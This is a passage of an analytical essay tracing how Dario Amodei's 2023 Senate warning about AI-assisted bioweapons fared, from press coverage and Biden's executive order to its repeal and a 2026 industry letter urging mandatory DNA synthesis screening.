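Much of the coverage mentioned the experts. Fox News quoted Amodei's whole sentence about "world-class biosecurity experts", while Reuters and The Washington Times (2023) mentioned biosecurity experts more briefly. None of the three identified the experts or noted that Amodei hadn't. Fox and the Washington Times included his admission that the models worked "incompletely and unreliably". Reuters ended its quotation just before those words, but added that AI could not yet help build such a weapon. All three left out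 the condition about guardrails in his written forecast, which Amodei had also omitted when he spoke.

The Washington Post reported the same prediction without mentioning any experts, so the warning was evidently newsworthy without them. It was also the most sceptical of the four, noting that talking up AI's potential could help companies sell it. Readers did not learn Gryphon's name until Semafor reported it in November.

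### The framework and the executive order

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after the hearing. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators wanted an independent body to license AI developers. Their framework also covered legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

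None of the framework's five headings mentions biology, and its main idea, licensing, did not come from Amodei. Altman had proposed a licensing agency in May, and Blumenthal already favoured licences when he opened the July hearing. In June, the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, had also told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software, as CSET noted in its analysis of the framework. Amodei's testimony may have added to the senators' urgency, but they could have written the same headings without it. Congress did not enact the licensing regime.

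The executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 was much closer to Amodei's warning. It covered powerful models that could, among other things, make it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use biological weapons. It required companies developing such models to tell the government how they protected the models from theft and how the models performed in red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on those tests, the reports had to include any results on whether a model lowered the barriers to biological weapons for people outside governments.

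Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might contribute to biological and other mass-casualty threats, and ordered a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Another provision led to rules that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

Amodei got part of what he had asked for. Companies had to report test results, but they could release a model without passing a test, so the stronger half of his second request was not met. NIST got a central role in testing, as he had suggested. He had not asked for the DNA rules.

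### Why the order does not prove the testimony worked

Biden said on 21 July, four days before the hearing, that he intended to take executive action on AI soon, according to The Washington Times. So the testimony can't have prompted the order, though it might have influenced some of its contents.

Even that is doubtful, because the White House had a more direct source. Casagrande gave his briefing with the box of test tubes in April 2023, three months before the hearing, in a secure building next to the White House. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a 2024 podcast episode, says the briefing alarmed officials and alerted them to the danger. If that is right, the White House had met Casagrande before the Senate heard about him secondhand, without his name.

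Several others were giving the same warning. Matheny had raised it in the Senate in March, and Semafor also mentions OpenAI, RAND and an Oxford University researcher. Anthropic had taken it to the UN Security Council earlier in July. Two days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She could have got the idea from any of them, so the effect of Amodei's testimony cannot be isolated.

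In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) traces DNA screening from voluntary industry practices to action by successive administrations and Congress. She attributes its political momentum to bipartisan security concerns, companies that wanted the requirements written into law, and biosecurity incidents. A bipartisan group of House and Senate members also pressed the Biden White House on screening in a letter, which Representative Julia Brownley's office described in *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*.

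Even if nobody who drafted the order had watched the hearing, Anthropic's study could still have shaped it, because the company had left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings. But it can't be shown that the chief executive made a difference by repeating the warning to a subcommittee.

Citations of the testimony would be some evidence that the warning had an effect in Washington. Anthropic cited it in a blog post the next day, Semafor quoted it, as did Egan and Rosenbach in their brief for the Belfer Center, and Seger and colleagues relied on the Washington Post's account of it. None of these is a government document. The executive order doesn't credit any witness, and Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was a one-page outline without references. But government documents of this kind rarely cite the sources of their ideas, so the missing citations are only weak evidence that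 the warning had no effect.

### The forum of 6 December 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" could not keep up with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. He and three colleagues held a series of closed forums instead. Casagrande spoke at the eighth, which covered risk and "doomsday scenarios".

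Senator Chuck Schumer's office listed 15 guests in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic sent a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, rather than Amodei. OpenAI sent Aleksander Madry, whose new preparedness team studied catastrophic dangers, including biological ones. Bengio and Russell returned. Malo Bourgon came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, and Martin Casado came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other guests came from a robot maker, a voice-security company and several research organisations.

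This was a much better setting than the July hearing for judging the biological claim. The man who had done the testing was there, and his statement included the caveat about search engines that the senators had most needed in July. People who thought the fears were exaggerated were also there and could challenge him.

Ng wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Omaar, who worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged policymakers in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims". She pointed out that technological breakthroughs often lead people to claim that humanity has acquired a power it can't control. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't help much once someone has offered some, because it counts equally against every alarming claim, true or false. Casagrande had test results,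 and a sceptic would have had to say what was wrong with the questions or the grading.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was not on the list. She could have argued with him on his own subject by asking how useful the answers would be in a laboratory.

Schumer told reporters that the panel had taken a calmer approach than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", with both immediate and long-term risks. He also thought competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, provided the leading companies built their models in a more modular way. This view was friendlier to open models than anything Amodei or Bengio had told the subcommittee in July.

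Schumer and his colleagues drew on the forums for the AI policy roadmap they published in May 2024. The Senate AI Working Group counted more than 150 experts who took part, so it would be very hard to trace any one recommendation to Casagrande's few minutes of remarks.

### What experiments suggest about the messenger

Amodei's position as a seller of AI could have made him more or less convincing. In a 1966 experiment, reported in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument for either weaker or stronger courts. Some thought it came from a convicted criminal, others from a respected public official. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones.

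An executive who tells senators that products like his might help terrorists, and that proper testing might slow his whole industry down, resembles a criminal asking for tougher courts, because he seems to be arguing against his own interest. But a listener who believes that alarm helps to sell AI or keeps competitors out will think he is serving his own interest. Blumenthal introduced Anthropic as a company founded to build AI that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", so he probably saw its testimony as going against the company's interest.

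Research on disclosed funding gives a better idea of the size of such effects. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the quality of each trial and who had paid for it. The 269 doctors who replied were less willing to prescribe a drug if its maker had funded the trial than if the National Institutes of Health had (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). At that ratio, if half the doctors would prescribe a drug after a publicly funded trial, about a third would after a company-funded one.

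The doctors discounted good industry trials as well as bad ones. But they still paid attention to quality, and their odds of prescribing were about three times as high after a very rigorous trial as after a middling one.

Senators in July 2023 knew that an AI company was behind the study, but they had no summary of its methods, so they could not credit it for rigour or mark it down for lacking a control group. If they had reacted as the doctors did, they would have discounted the result somewhat because of who paid for it. There is no sign that they did, even from Hawley, who distrusted the industry.

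Neither experiment is much use for predicting how a senator will respond to a witness. The doctors were judging work in their own field, in private, with nothing to gain politically. A senator hears testimony in public, has staff to check it, and must consider voters, party and what could pass, so even one who believes all of it may not act.

In May, Altman mentioned biological agents to the Senate without citing specialists, and senators did not pursue the remark. In July, Amodei cited experts, and the chairman repeated his dates. The experts may have made the difference, but the comparison is rough because Amodei also had a finding to report and made biology the centre of his testimony.

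### Repeal and neglect

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The DNA-screening rules that came from it lasted a little longer. Trump told officials to revise them by August 2025, but the revision had still not appeared a year after that deadline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

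Former officials said that as many as 30 people had worked on biosecurity in the White House by the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time. Those who filled in included a part-timer from RAND and a junior fellow without a security clearance. A White House official called the Biden-era screening policy inadequate and said the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing". AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported screening, but many of the people who knew how to write such a policy had left.

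The new administration also distrusted the company leaders who gave the warning. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model later led officials to reconsider.

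Officials who had rejected government oversight of unreleased AI models began to support it in spring 2026 because a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks. Amodei's biological warning had been on the record for almost three years by then. The demonstration of hacking apparently persuaded them more than his forecast had, perhaps because they could see a computer break-in for themselves and did not have to take an expert's word for it.

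The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give government agencies 30 days to review their most advanced models before release. The review covers cybersecurity but not biology, as the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* pointed out (mattsbiodefense, 2026). Officials were taking more interest in biology by August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a series of briefings between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies.

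### The letter of June 2026

Two days after Trump signed that order, Amodei warned Congress again, this time in an open letter he signed with his rivals Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The letter called for a law on synthetic DNA and RNA. According to Quartz (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also signed it. Meta's previous chief AI scientist, LeCun, had accused three of these companies' leaders of seeking regulatory capture.

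The signatories wanted every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA to screen its orders and customers and keep records of what it sells. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that they wrote of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". This is a more carefully worded version of the argument Amodei made in 2023.

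| | Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | Open letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI may supply all the missing knowledge | AI may meaningfully erode the knowledge barriers |
| Urgency | Safeguards needed by 2025 or 2026 | Congress should act this session |
| Main request on biology | Compulsory tests of AI models | Compulsory screening and records for DNA and RNA orders |
| Who would have to comply | AI developers | DNA and RNA sellers |
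| Specialists | Unnamed collaborators in a private study | Named signatories |

By 2026, specialists who had been in the background were signing a letter under their own names, which senators could read. Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, life scientists and national security experts from both parties among its signatories. The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, which published a companion brief citing research.

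The request also depends much less on trusting anyone's account of AI, because screening makes dangerous material harder to get whether or not a chatbot can supply the knowledge. In 2023, 1a3orn had asked whether knowledge was the real obstacle. Someone who thinks it isn't has, if anything, more reason to support controls on materials. The newsletter's author supported the law despite thinking there was "still a huge question" about how many people could make a weapon even with a model's help.

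Some of the companies that would have to comply, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. This probably helped, because they seemed to be arguing against their own interest. But many of the largest suppliers already screen their orders voluntarily, so a law would add little to their costs and more to those of competitors that don't. The AI companies were asking Congress to regulate an industry other than their own.

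mattsbiodefense noticed that OpenAI had announced a biodefence programme the same day, and called the letter "a coordinated PR moment" as well as a good idea. AI companies, in the newsletter's image, were selling the antidote to their own poison. WIRED, which the newsletter quotes, described screening as a rare point of agreement among libertarians, progressives, researchers and rival executives. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the proposal "noncontroversial", though as one of its organisers he would be expected to.

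Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had already introduced a bill in Congress in February, so the letter could help it pass but didn't inspire it. Klobuchar had been at the 2023 hearing, where she asked about election deepfakes and telephone scams. There is no way to know whether Amodei's remarks there influenced her.

Ossoff, who had prompted Altman's remark about biological agents in 2023, wrote to the White House's science office about three weeks after the letter. He asked whether the government should regulate the use of AI in biology, whether existing oversight was sufficient, and what further authority the office needed from Congress (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026)). In mid-August, the office's revised screening policy was a year overdue.
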